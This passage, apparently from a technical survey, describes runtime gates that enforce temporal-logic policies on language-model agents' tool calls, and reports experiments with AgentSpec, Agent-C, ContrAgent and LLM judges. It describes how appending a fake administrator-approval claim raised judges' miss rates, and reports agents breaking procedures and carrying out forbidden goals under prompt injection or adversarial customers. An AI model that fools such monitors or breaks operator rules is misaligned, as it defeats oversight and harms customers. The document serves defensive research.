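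*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) uses similar deadlines for industrial controllers. Such deadlines suit a controller better than a language-model agent, because a controller repeats a short cycle of reading sensors and sending commands, while an agent has no such regular cycle. A system signal that malware can't forge or suppress marks the end of each cycle, so a deadline of three cycles always arrives while the controller is running.

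Refusing `end` gives the agent more freedom, because it can do other work before confirming. This works only if the session closes through an action the gate can refuse. Many harnesses instead end the session when the model's reply contains no tool call. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a "Stop" hook that can make the agent continue at that point. The hook comes with a warning to check whether the agent is already continuing because of it, since the agent could otherwise run indefinitely. Limiting the number of refusals prevents this loop but lets the session end with an unconfirmed refund.

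What a gate can enforce also depends on which hook it uses. Anthropic's documentation lists "Stop" among the hooks that run once per turn, while a separate hook runs once per session. A gate that used "Stop" for obligation 5 would require a confirmation even when the agent only paused to ask the customer a question. The documentation also lists the `EndConversation` tool as an exception to the hooks that run on every tool call, so a gate that relies only on those hooks can't refuse it.

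The third method is for the gate to confirm the refund itself. The monitors of Lanotte and colleagues do something similar when a compromised controller doesn't issue the correct commands. The shop's gate could call `confirm` as soon as the payment service reports success, using the order number and amount from the refund. The gate needs all the information that the notice requires and permission to use the tool. Its own actions must also follow the other rules. If the refund was the ninth action, the gate must insert a checkpoint before the confirmation, because obligation 8 reserves position 10. If the shop controls the refund tool's code, the tool could send the notice instead.

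| Problem after the refund | Deadline in actions | Refusing `end` | Gate confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops acting | no notice | no notice, and the session stays open | the gate sends the notice |
| The harness and the gate crash | no notice | no notice | no notice unless another process takes over |
| The confirmation tool is down | the gate soon refuses all other actions | the agent can't close the session | the gate has to retry |

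The gate needs a record outside its own memory to survive a crash. Before the payment, it can record in a database that order 17 may need a notice, then mark the entry complete once the notice has gone out. After a restart, another process looks for incomplete entries. If the crash came between sending the notice and marking the entry, Ana gets the notice twice, which does little harm.

An incomplete entry doesn't prove that the payment happened, because the crash may have come first. The process must check with the payment service before it tells Ana that she has her money. A timeout at the payment service creates the same uncertainty. Until the service reports the outcome, the process can truthfully tell Ana only that the refund is pending.

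If the confirmation tool is down for long, the agent can't both meet obligation 5 and close the session. The shop could relax the rule so that every refund needs either a confirmation or an entry in a list of notices to send later. The gate can guarantee the relaxed rule by adding the entry before it allows the refund. If the database is down, the gate refuses the refund before any money moves. The notice may still arrive late, but sending it no longer depends on the agent or on an open session.

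### Rules that leave no way to finish

Two sensible rules can together block every action. Suppose the shop requires a confirmation immediately after each refund, and the agent makes a refund at position 9. The new rule requires the next action to be `confirm`, but obligation 8 requires it to be `checkpoint`, so the gate refuses every action, including `end`.

Ligatti and Reddy give a smaller example, in which one policy requires a program to open a certain file first and another requires it to open a different file first. Schneider also observed that some safety properties leave a program with no permitted next step, but left open whether such properties matter in practice. The refund rules suggest that such properties can arise easily when people write rules separately.

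An agent can also be stuck while it still has permitted actions. Suppose the shop changes `confirm` to email the customer's private address, because a notice in the chat doesn't reach a customer who has left. This counts as an external email under obligation 2. Ana's order is confidential, and she is already verified.

| Proposed action | Obligation 2 | Obligation 5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
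| `read_order(17)` | permits | permits | allow |
| `approve(17)` | permits | permits | allow |
| `refund(17, $40)` | permits | permits | allow |
| `confirm` | forbids | permits | refuse |
| `end` | permits | forbids | refuse |

The agent can still read orders and email colleagues, but it can never close the session. If obligation 5 is written as a restriction on `end`, neither the two separate monitors nor a monitor for both rules together reports a violation, because a session that stops after the refund breaks neither safety property. The developer has to require separately that the agent can always reach `end`. Lanotte and colleagues likewise require that enforcement never creates a deadlock, in addition to soundness and transparency.

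For finite-state monitors, software can find these dead ends before deployment. It builds the product automaton and marks every live state in which the gate allows `end`. It then marks each live state from which some allowed action leads to a marked state, and repeats this until there are no more states to mark. Any live state without a mark is a dead end.

In the example, the product combines the states N and C of obligation 2 with the states "clear" and "owing" of obligation 5. The gate allows `end` in both "clear" states. A confirmation leads from N with "owing" to N with "clear". C with "owing" is the dead end, because no allowed action leads from it to a marked state.

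The developer could turn the dead end into a rejecting sink, which would make the gate refuse the step before it. The gate would then refuse all refunds after the agent reads a confidential order. It would also have to refuse every `read_order` while a refund was unconfirmed, because it can't tell beforehand whether the order is confidential. No session would get stuck, but customers with confidential orders could never get a refund. It would be better to exempt from obligation 2 a fixed notice that contains only the refund amount.

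The search assumes that every tool works. If `checkpoint` is down at position 10, obligation 8 alone traps the agent. Failed calls can also use up permissions. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into gates, requires a new user confirmation when the agent retries a failed write, so that the agent can't deviate from what the user approved. If the shop applied this rule to supervisors' approvals, a payment that failed after the supervisor had gone home would have to wait until the next day.

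When the gate in *NOMOS* refuses a call, it returns an error that names the rule the call broke, so the agent can plan again. This helps only if the rules still allow some way to finish. The shop should therefore add an action that hands the session to an employee, and exempt that action from every other rule.

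## From written rules to predicates and formulas

Companies write their policies in prose, so someone has to turn each sentence into a rule that a gate can check. Suppose the shop's handbook says, "Confirm a customer's identity before sending out their personal data." A developer might translate this as `G(send → O verify)`, where `send` is true of every `send_email` call and `verify` is true of every `verify` call.

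The formula's temporal operators correctly require a verification before any sending. But the formula doesn't define which actions count as sending, when a verification counts, whose verification is required, or what personal data is. A mistake in any of these definitions makes the policy wrong even if the formula is correct.

### Which actions count

Suppose the shop also has a tool `share_link`, which creates a web link to an order that anyone can open. Calling it has the same effect as emailing the order, but `send` is false for that call. The agent can then publish Ana's order without verifying her, and the resulting trace still satisfies the formula. The developer should define the predicate by the effect of the call and list every tool that has that effect.

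A general shell command is harder to classify, because one tool name covers thousands of possible actions. The gate could search the command's text for known upload programs, but it would miss a script called `sync.py` that sends the same data. The shop could remove the shell, replace it with a few fixed commands, or run it without network access. It could also treat every shell call as one that might send data, but then the agent couldn't even list files before verifying a customer.

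The developer must also decide how to handle unclassified tools. If every predicate is false for an unknown tool, renaming `send_email` to `email_send` disables the rule without warning. In the automata that Ray analyses, the conditions must cover every possible input, and any case the author left out leads to the rejecting state, so a gate built this way refuses unknown tools.

If the shop wants to allow unknown tools, the safe default for each predicate depends on its role in the formula. `send` should default to true because it triggers the requirement, and `verify` should default to false because it fulfils the requirement. The agent could then use a new tool only after verifying a customer.

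### When an action counts as completed

As with obligation 1, `verify` should be true only if the lookup succeeded. Otherwise, the agent could look up an address that doesn't exist, receive an error and then send the data.

Kamath and colleagues' rule for reading orders includes this condition but accepts only a lookup by email. The shop's policy also allows name and zip code, so this rule, used alone, would block access to the order of a customer who had identified themselves that way.

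Another of their rules has the opposite problem. The policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the formula accepts any payment identifier that contains the text `gift_card`. A refund to a stranger's gift card would therefore pass unless the refund tool or another rule checked the owner.

Timeouts also require a choice, because the call may or may not have worked. A verification with an unknown outcome shouldn't count, since counting it would give the agent a permission. An email with an unknown outcome should count towards the limit of ten, since it may have reached the recipient.

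### Whose verification, and for how long

The first formula also lets the agent verify Ana and then send out Ben's data. To prevent this, the gate can store verifications by customer, but it must still determine when they expire. The table compares four ways of storing them.

| What happens | Per session | Per customer | Per customer and day | Per customer and session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify Ana, then send Ben's data in the same chat | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse |
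| Verify Ana, then send her data in a new chat that afternoon | refuse | allow | allow | refuse |
| Verify Ana, then send her data in a new chat the next day | refuse | allow | refuse | refuse |

A new chat may come from a different person who claims to be Ana, so the shop should store verifications per customer and session. The rule becomes `∀c G(sends_data(c) → O verified(c))`, with a new record for every session. A daily key would be a mistake for verification, but it suits the $500 cap, which has to cover all of a customer's sessions.

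The temporal pattern can also omit a condition in the written rule. Xiao and colleagues list the rule that after reading untrusted content, an agent must reconfirm before sending an email. Their formula has the form `¬send W reconfirm`, which doesn't mention untrusted content. It therefore forbids sending a first email without reconfirmation even when the agent has read nothing untrusted. It also permits `reconfirm, read_untrusted, send`, where the agent reconfirms before the reading instead of after it. The formula `G(send → ¬(¬reconfirm S read_untrusted))` expresses the written rule, because it forbids sending only when the agent has read untrusted content and has not reconfirmed since.

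### Predicates from fields and predicates from judgement

Software can decide many predicates exactly from the fields of a call or from stored state. The catalogue of Xiao and colleagues includes checks on whether a file path lies within a permitted folder, whether an argument equals a stored value such as the caller's identity, and how many times in a row the agent has called the same tool.

These predicates can be very reliable. Xiao and colleagues examined 5,435 recorded runs in which an agent had broken a customer-service procedure, and their rules caught 75.1 percent of them. When they replaced the most influential predicate, whether the main action had succeeded, with its true value, the figure rose only to 75.4 percent. They attribute the missed runs to gaps in what the rules covered rather than to wrong predicate values.

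"Contains personal data" is different because no field holds the answer. A pattern can find phone numbers and email addresses, but it misses "the woman at number 12 who sent back the wheelchair". The pattern is deterministic, but its answer can still be wrong. A language model can judge the meaning of the text, but it is sometimes wrong too.

Ray tested 23 such judges, including open models, closed models and dedicated safety classifiers. The judges scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo for how likely each was to break a safety, privacy or similar policy. The set contained 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 goals of prompt-injection attacks, which counted as violations. Ray measured performance by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random violation higher than a random compliant item, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation.

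The judges' AUC ranged from .660 to .858, and larger models weren't consistently better. These numbers don't measure how a judge would perform in a deployed gate, because the judges received only the instruction, without the conversation or the tool call. For example, "Send this file to Mark" is harmless if it came from the user but an attack if it came from a web page.

In a separate test, Ray gave judges pairs with identical calls and text, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised version higher in almost every pair (.967, where .5 is chance), but a 3-billion-parameter model reached only .561. A judge should therefore be given the source of an instruction, but it must also be capable of using that information.

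#### What a guarantee then requires

A gate enforces a formula only as accurately as the formula's predicates are labelled. If a judge misses 10 percent of emails with personal data and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten such emails is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Even a correctly working automaton allows each missed email, because it acts on the wrong label.

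One can choose the judge's threshold to limit its miss rate. The method, conformal calibration, uses *n* known violations and a target miss rate δ:

1. Sort the judge's scores for the *n* violations from lowest to highest.
2. Compute (*n* + 1)δ and round it down to a whole number *k*.
3. Set the threshold to the *k*-th lowest score, and block everything at or above it. If *k* is 0, block everything.

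The miss rate is then at most δ on average, if future violations resemble the known ones. Ray used half of the 35 violations for calibration, so *n* was 17 or 18. At a 5 percent target, (*n* + 1)δ is below 1, and the method blocked everything for all 23 judges. At a 10 percent target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of compliant items.

More examples would help, but long sessions require many. The simplest version of the method divides the session's risk target by the number of judged emails, so a 5 percent target for a session with 20 judged emails becomes 0.25 percent per email. With fewer than 399 known violations, it then blocks everything. Calibrating on whole sessions avoids the division but needs comparable sessions with known outcomes.

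The guarantee also fails if an attacker can change the judge's input. Ray appended a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, including Gemma, whose rate rose from 22.9 to 80.0 percent. For the other three, including two Claude models, the change was within the margin of error. Such a claim doesn't affect the $500 cap, because its predicate checks only the amount.

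The shop can sometimes replace a judged predicate with a stricter exact one. For example, it could treat every outgoing message as containing personal data once the agent has read an order. The gate would then refuse some harmless messages, but it wouldn't depend on a model's judgement.

### Translating policies with language models

Language models can also write the formulas. They must find the shape of the formula, such as `G(a → O b)`, and connect *a* and *b* to actual tools and facts. On the benchmark in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), models were often very successful at finding the shape but notably worse at making the connections.

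*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested both parts together by giving models a requirement and a list of permitted propositions. GPT-4o's formula was equivalent to the correct one 8.3 percent of the time, or 14.7 percent when the prompt included five examples. The paper's own system reached 27.8 percent. The examples raised GPT-4o's share of grammatically valid formulas from 67.4 to 78.2 percent, so they mostly helped with format. The most common error was using a proposition that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do considerably better.

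A well-formed formula with the right propositions can still reverse the if-then relationship in a requirement. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), several models made this error on the same requirement. If "a refund needs an approval" were translated as `G(approve → F refund)`, the agent would have to issue a refund after every approval and could also issue refunds without approval.

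*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that translation success fell as formulas grew larger and their temporal operators were more deeply nested, while the length of the English text had a less consistent effect. Some errors came from the wording of the English. When human reviewers rewrote 29.3 percent of the benchmark's sentences, the average success rate rose by 9.28 percentage points in one setting and 10.65 in the other.

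Kamath and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated a shop's policies into their rule language, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, then handled ordinary customer requests under these rules. Its compliance and task success were the same as with hand-written rules. The generated rules tended to include extra checks, which the hand-written set had placed under other tools.

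This experiment measured what the agent did, not how many rules were correct. A missing rule doesn't affect the result if no customer's request leads the agent to break it, and the test didn't include the adversarial requests that the paper used elsewhere. A developer who relies on generated rules should also test them on sessions designed to break each one.

Xiao and colleagues restrict the model by having it write a formula with placeholders, which ordinary software then fills with predicates from the fixed catalogue. The system translates each formula back into English for a human reviewer, who still has to notice what is missing, such as the untrusted reading in the rule about reconfirmation. Elkoussy and Perez avoid automatic translation by having people write rules in terms of tool names and their arguments. This prevents invented propositions, but the author can still choose the wrong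 tool or reverse the rule.

### Rules that never do anything

A solver checks whether a rule can ever fire by searching for a trace that violates it. Suppose the shop requires a senior manager's approval for refunds above $500: `G((refund ∧ above500) → O senior)`. This rule can fire on its own, but it is redundant when combined with the $500 daily cap, because the gate already refuses every such refund. The solver detects the redundancy when it searches for a trace that violates the new rule while complying with the cap and finds none.

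The solver also needs a condition stating that `above500` and `fits` cannot both be true of the same refund. A solver for propositional logic treats them as unrelated names, so without this condition it would find an impossible trace in which both are true. Xiao and colleagues add such facts as extra conditions, for example that a count of at most 5 excludes a count above 7. Ray proved that no algorithm can answer the question in every case for policies with general counters.

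A rule that passes this check can still be useless. For example, the solver can't detect the misnamed tool `send_mail` mentioned earlier, because the logic doesn't include the fact that `send_mail` never occurs. The developer has to look at real or simulated sessions to find this kind of error.

Checking that the sessions satisfy the rule isn't enough, because they may satisfy it vacuously, without ever triggering it. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) gives the usual example, `G(req → F grant)`, which is true of every trace without a request. *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (2023) counts each occurrence of the trigger as a fulfilment or a violation, depending on whether the trace meets the resulting requirement. The table does this for obligation 5, `G(refund → F confirm)`.

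| Trace | Triggers | Fulfilled | Violated | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `refund, confirm, end` | 1 | 1 | 0 | true |
| `refund, confirm, refund, end` | 2 | 1 | 1 | false |
| `send_email, end` | 0 | 0 | 0 | true, vacuously |

If a thousand test sessions satisfy the rule but none contains a trigger, the test provides no evidence about confirmations. Some formulas, such as `¬read W verify`, don't have an explicit trigger, so *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) uses a notation in which the rule's author names the trigger, which would be `read` here.

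Commercial hardware and software verification tools routinely check for vacuity, building on work from 2001. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), no equivalent check exists for the hand-written commands and test suites that serve as gates in most agent harnesses. A simple substitute is to write, for each rule, at least one session that the gate must refuse.

### Finding conflicting rules

Different departments can write rules that are reasonable separately but impossible to follow together. Suppose the shop opens an anonymous chat with these rules:

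| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Read an order before any refund | `¬refund W read` |
| Verify the customer before reading an order | `¬read W verify` |
| Get an approval before any refund | `¬refund W approve` |
| Verify the customer before requesting an approval | `¬approve W verify` |
| Never verify anyone in the anonymous chat | `G ¬verify` |
| Confirm every refund | `G(refund → F confirm)` |

A solver finds no conflict among the six rules, because a session in which the agent only answers a question satisfies them all. But the shop also wants the chat to handle refunds. When the developer adds `F refund`, which requires at least one refund, no trace satisfies the whole set.

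The next step is to find which rules cause the conflict. A minimal unsatisfiable core is a set of rules that no trace can satisfy together, but that some trace can satisfy if any one rule is removed. One core here consists of `F refund` and three rules that require a reading before a refund, require verification before a reading, and, in the case of the rule from the chat, forbid verification. The table shows that all four formulas are necessary for the conflict.

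| Formula removed | A trace that satisfies the other three |
|---|---|
| `F refund` | `send_email, end` |
| `¬refund W read` | `refund, end` |
| `¬read W verify` | `read_order, refund, end` |
| `G ¬verify` | `verify, read_order, refund, end` |

Software can find a core by removing one rule at a time, leaving the rule out if the remaining rules still conflict and putting it back otherwise. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* presents four other algorithms, which adapt existing methods for checking satisfiability. They find one conflicting set of rules, not necessarily a minimal one. Resolving the conflict in one core, even a minimal one, may not repair the policy. If the shop let the agent read orders without verification, the refund would still be impossible because the approval also needs a verification. The rules that still conflict form a second core, which contains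 `F refund`, the two rules about approvals and `G ¬verify`.

*Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lists all the cores. It first looks for minimal sets of rules that no trace up to a certain length satisfies. A longer trace may still satisfy some of these sets. For example, no trace of three actions satisfies a rule that requires the tenth action to exist and be a checkpoint, but a trace of ten actions can. The method therefore checks each set again without the length limit, discards the satisfiable ones, and repeats the search with longer traces. The number of cores can grow exponentially with the number of rules, so listing all of them isn't always practical.

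Not every core is a real conflict. For example, if one rule applies only in the anonymous chat and another only in chats with logged-in customers, a check that assumes both conditions at once will fail even though the rules never apply together. Xiao and colleagues therefore report a core only if the assumptions of its rules can all hold at the same time.

Both cores in the example contain `F refund` and `G ¬verify`, so dropping either formula resolves the whole conflict. The shop has to decide whether to let the agent verify customers in the anonymous chat or send anyone who wants a refund to another channel.

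## What experiments on language-model agents have measured

Because a gate can't make an agent finish its task, experiments have to measure both how often agents break the rules and how many tasks they complete. There are published results of this kind for four systems: AgentSpec, Agent-C, ContrAgent and AgentLTL.

### How the four systems state and enforce rules

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents the simplest design. A rule names a triggering event, a list of conditions and a response. For example, before a money transfer, if the recipient isn't a family member, AgentSpec asks the user to confirm. It can also stop the run, ask the model to re-examine its plan, or run a predefined action. The conditions are Python functions that receive the user's request and the history of the run. For obligation 1, the trigger would be `read_order`, and a function would search the history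 for a successful `verify`. AgentSpec can therefore enforce rules about the order of actions, but the check on that order is written in ordinary Python.

Agent-C's rules use operators such as `Before` and `After` to specify the order of calls, and they can include conditions on arguments, earlier results and stored data. For example, a rule can require the agent to close any file it opens. Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into a logical formula, and a solver searches for a continuation that complies. If the solver doesn't find one, Agent-C discards the call. An open-weight model then generates another call from the same point. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers don't fully expose, so for their models Agent-C sends the whole prompt again.

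ContrAgent, the system that uses the LTLf contracts with external counters described earlier, checks them during a session by simple progression instead of full automata, so it can report some violations late. After a refusal, it sends the model a message that names the contract and can suggest a next step, such as checking the policy first. Two of the paper's three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and the implementation started from that company's open-source software.

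AgentLTL uses temporal formulas with quantifiers both to block calls and to score runs. Each rule has a weight, and a run's score is 1 minus the violated rules' share of the total weight. If an agent breaks rules with a combined weight of 10 out of 40, the run scores 0.75. AgentLTL blocks calls only to enforce rules that have bad prefixes, and it checks the other rules when the run ends.

### Risky code, household hazards and traffic laws

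Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. According to their table, the agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of these programs. The paper reports detection in more than 90 percent of cases, which matches the table if one excludes two categories (58 programs in total) where the code did not contain the requested bug. Wang and colleagues then reviewed the 333 flagged programs, acting as the user, and allowed 58 of them as harmless.

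The rules were written from descriptions of the same risks, so the result shows that AgentSpec can express such rules but gives less evidence about risks that a rule's author didn't foresee.

A second test used an agent that controls a robot arm. Without rules, it completed up to 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with them it completed none. With rules, its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. In one hazardous task, the agent fills a mug with water, picks it up, finds a laptop and pours. The `pour` action doesn't include a target, so the rule has to take the target from an earlier step. In a third test, a driving agent complied with traffic rules in all eight scenarios.

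The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. These rules caught 87.3 percent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, the paper gives 95.6 percent both as the rules' precision and as the share of hazards they stopped. These are different quantities, and it is unclear which one the figure measures. One generated rule banned all pouring, which prevented the robot from watering a plant.

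### Customer service with a solver in the loop

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with a language model playing the customer. They added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as the details of another person's order. "Conformance" is the share of runs that follow the specified rules, and "utility" is the share that also complete the task. The table gives the percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

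| Tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 93.0 | 100 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Airline | 70.0 | 100 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| Retail, adversarial | 23.5 | 100 | – | – |
| Airline, adversarial | 47.1 | 100 | – | – |

The paper's abstract reports that conformance rose from 77.4 to 100 percent. These figures cover all 199 tasks, including the adversarial ones, which partly explain the low starting figure. The abstract also reports a rise in utility from 71.8 to 75.2 percent, but these values can't be reproduced from the tables. Combining the tables' results for the 165 ordinary tasks gives a rise from 66.1 to 69.3 percent. Both gains are about three percentage points.

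Claude carried out the forbidden goal in 5 of the 17 adversarial retail tasks (29.4 percent) without Agent-C and in none with it. Each task accounts for almost six percentage points, so the exact rate is uncertain.

Conformance of 100 percent means that the runs complied with the rules as the researchers encoded them. A refund to a stranger's gift card could still count as conformant under the loose payment rule mentioned earlier. Some other rules require the customer's explicit approval, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the approval in the trace. If an agent called this tool without asking the customer, the trace would still show an approval.

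The definition of utility also favours enforcement, because a run that completes the task but breaks a rule counts as a failure. Blocking a forbidden call in such a run can't lower utility, and it raises utility if the agent then completes the task without breaking a rule. A company would also want to know how many customers got what they asked for, whether or not the agent followed every rule.

The comparison with other guardrails used only open-weight models. The table gives the percentages for the largest, Qwen3-32B, on ordinary tasks.

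| Guardrail | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |

DynaGuard's second language model prevented many violations, but the agent then completed very few retail tasks. AgentSpec did much better, and its airline utility was slightly higher than Agent-C's. Kamath and colleagues didn't run DynaGuard or AgentSpec with Claude or GPT-5 because, they said, neither framework can guarantee conformance. They therefore didn't measure Agent-C's advantage over the two frameworks with a stronger model.

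### Procedures in a gate or in the prompt

Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with simply putting a company's rules in the prompt. They used SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow standard operating procedures in seven domains, such as banking and healthcare. They ran 40 tasks per domain three times each with Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Success" is the percentage of permitted requests that the agent completed, and "safety" is the percentage of forbidden requests that it didn't carry out.

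| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91 | 32 | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64 | 94 | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24 | 98 | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the second model prevented most forbidden actions, but they also prevented many permitted ones, and more of them as procedures grew longer. With the procedure in the prompt, success fell from 87 percent on tasks with one or two constraints to 18 percent on tasks with ten or more. With ContrAgent, success was 78 percent on the shortest procedures, below the prompt's 87 percent, and 100 percent on the longest. Both methods had 100 percent safety on tasks with one or two constraints.

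A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, often failed to follow the procedure in its prompt, and safety with that method dropped from 94 to 45 percent. ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98 percent because its decisions don't depend on the model, but its success rate fell from 90 to 68 percent.

The same contracts did less well in the paper's appendix, where they caught about three quarters of the violations in recorded runs from 23 models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the main test, the share was 54.7 percent. If ContrAgent had caught that share in the live test, safety would have risen from 32 to about 69 percent instead of 98. The recorded runs may contain different kinds of violations, but the paper doesn't explain the gap. False alarms were rare, affecting less than 1 percent of the safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

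The recorded runs also suggest that stronger models need a gate less often. The sample contains 417 unsafe runs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 from GPT-5. Most of the live results above come from models released in 2025, so a gate may improve current models' compliance by less.

### What the agent does after a refusal

Elkoussy and Perez kept the rules fixed and changed how the gate responds to a violation. Their test has twelve task templates. In one, the agent gets a list of numbers, passes even numbers to one tool and odd numbers to another, and adds up the results. The tools do integer arithmetic and have neutral names such as `tool_a`, so the agent can't guess the procedure from them. A program carries out each task correctly in 2 to 50 tool calls, and the rules come from this reference run.

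Seven models each completed 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline, the gate didn't intervene. Under "block-and-warn", it blocked a violating call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it with the same arguments, which agents rarely did. Under "soft-block", the gate ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives the average compliance score.

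| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five models and reduced it for the two with the highest baseline scores. According to the paper's text, soft-block was the worst setting for four models, but its table shows this for only three: Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi. For Qwen3.5, soft-block was the best setting. A low score under soft-block doesn't necessarily mean that more forbidden calls ran, because many of the rules require certain calls, and an agent whose run ends early can't make them.

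Most violations concerned order. In the baseline, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4 percent of runs but passed only 15.3 percent of the checks on the overall sequence. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often make calls in parallel that they should make one after another. The tools in this benchmark only calculate, so a different order can still produce the right answer. Order matters more for the refund assistant, because a later approval doesn't undo a refund it has already paid.

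Elkoussy and Perez also used the same score in training, as the largest part of the reward for Qwen3-4B, a small model. Across the benchmark, the model's compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its share of correct answers from 13.4 to 57.2 percent, while its average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. They trained only this model, so larger models might benefit less.

Agent-C's results also depend on what happens after a refusal. Kamath and colleagues tested two methods with Qwen3-8B, regenerating the rejected call and resending the whole prompt. Both gave 100 percent conformance, but retail utility was 42.1 percent with regeneration and 36.5 percent with resending. Resending also required the model to generate about 67 percent more text.

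### Whole systems and notations

The gap between Agent-C and AgentSpec could therefore have several causes. With Qwen3-8B, AgentSpec's retail utility was 29.4 percent, about 13 points below Agent-C's. Without regeneration, Agent-C's lead fell to about 7 points. Those 7 points could come from the rule language, or from how Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for each system. AgentSpec's conditions are Python functions, so a developer could probably write one that queries the shop's database, although Kamath and colleagues argue that AgentSpec can't refer to the tools' stored data.

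All four studies compare whole systems. None of the papers' main texts reports a test that changes only the notation while keeping the agent, the rules and the response to violations the same. The results therefore don't show that LTLf works better than a hand-written automaton or a Python function.

Such a test might find no difference in the agent's behaviour. Two correct versions of the same policy allow and refuse the same calls, so the agent would face identical conditions if the refusal messages also matched. It would be more useful to give developers the same written policy, have them encode it in different notations, and count their mistakes. The surveys of LTL and LTLf users described earlier measured such mistakes, but not for agent policies in competing notations.

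### Tests on recorded runs

Replaying recorded runs takes less computation than running agents again, and it lets researchers test every rule set on the same actions. Xiao and colleagues tested their contracts on recorded runs of 22 models under AgentDojo's prompt-injection attacks. The contracts treat a value, such as an email address, as untrusted if it appears in a tool's output but not in the user's request. They block a call with side effects if its target is untrusted and isn't on the task's list of legitimate targets. With the contracts, the share of successful attacks fell from 18.0 to 5.3 percent.

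The list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A deployed gate has no such solutions, so it would probably block more legitimate calls or miss more attacks.

A second version used contracts learned from recorded attacks and reduced the rate to 1.7 percent. But the contracts were tested on those same attacks, so this figure doesn't predict how well they would stop new ones. Xiao and colleagues describe this version as a diagnostic and treat the first as their main result.

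The GPT-4o experiment compared ContrAgent with defences whose results AgentDojo had already published. Without a defence, 47.7 percent of attacks succeeded. The first version of ContrAgent reduced this to 11.1 percent, and the agent completed 71.8 percent of tasks when there were no attacks. With a defence in which a language model removes unneeded tools beforehand, the agent completed the same share of tasks and only 6.8 percent of attacks succeeded.

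A replay can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal. After the first block, Xiao and colleagues count the attack as stopped and the user's task as failed. A live agent might follow the attacker's instructions in some other way, or recover and finish the task, so the true rates of attack and task success could both be higher. Of the attacks that got past ContrAgent, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent.

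Recorded runs also reveal violations that outcome tests miss. In τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, an agent passes a task if the database ends in the correct state. Xiao and colleagues added 37 rules from the written policies. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed in all four attempts, first judged by outcome alone and then also requiring that no attempt broke a rule.

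| Domain | Outcome only | With all rules | Without the rule on mixed turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 59.6 | 0 | 59 |
| Airline | 36.0 | 0 | 26 |
| Telecom | 25.4 | 0 | 19 |

One rule reduced the score to zero by forbidding a message to the customer and a tool call in the same turn. Claude broke it in 97 to 99 percent of the runs with a correct outcome. Without this rule, the retail score is almost the same as the score for the outcome alone. Other violations are more likely to matter to a customer. In the telecom domain, OpenAI's o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage in 46 percent of its otherwise successful runs. Because one minor rule can dominate the total, it helps to look at violations of each rule separately.

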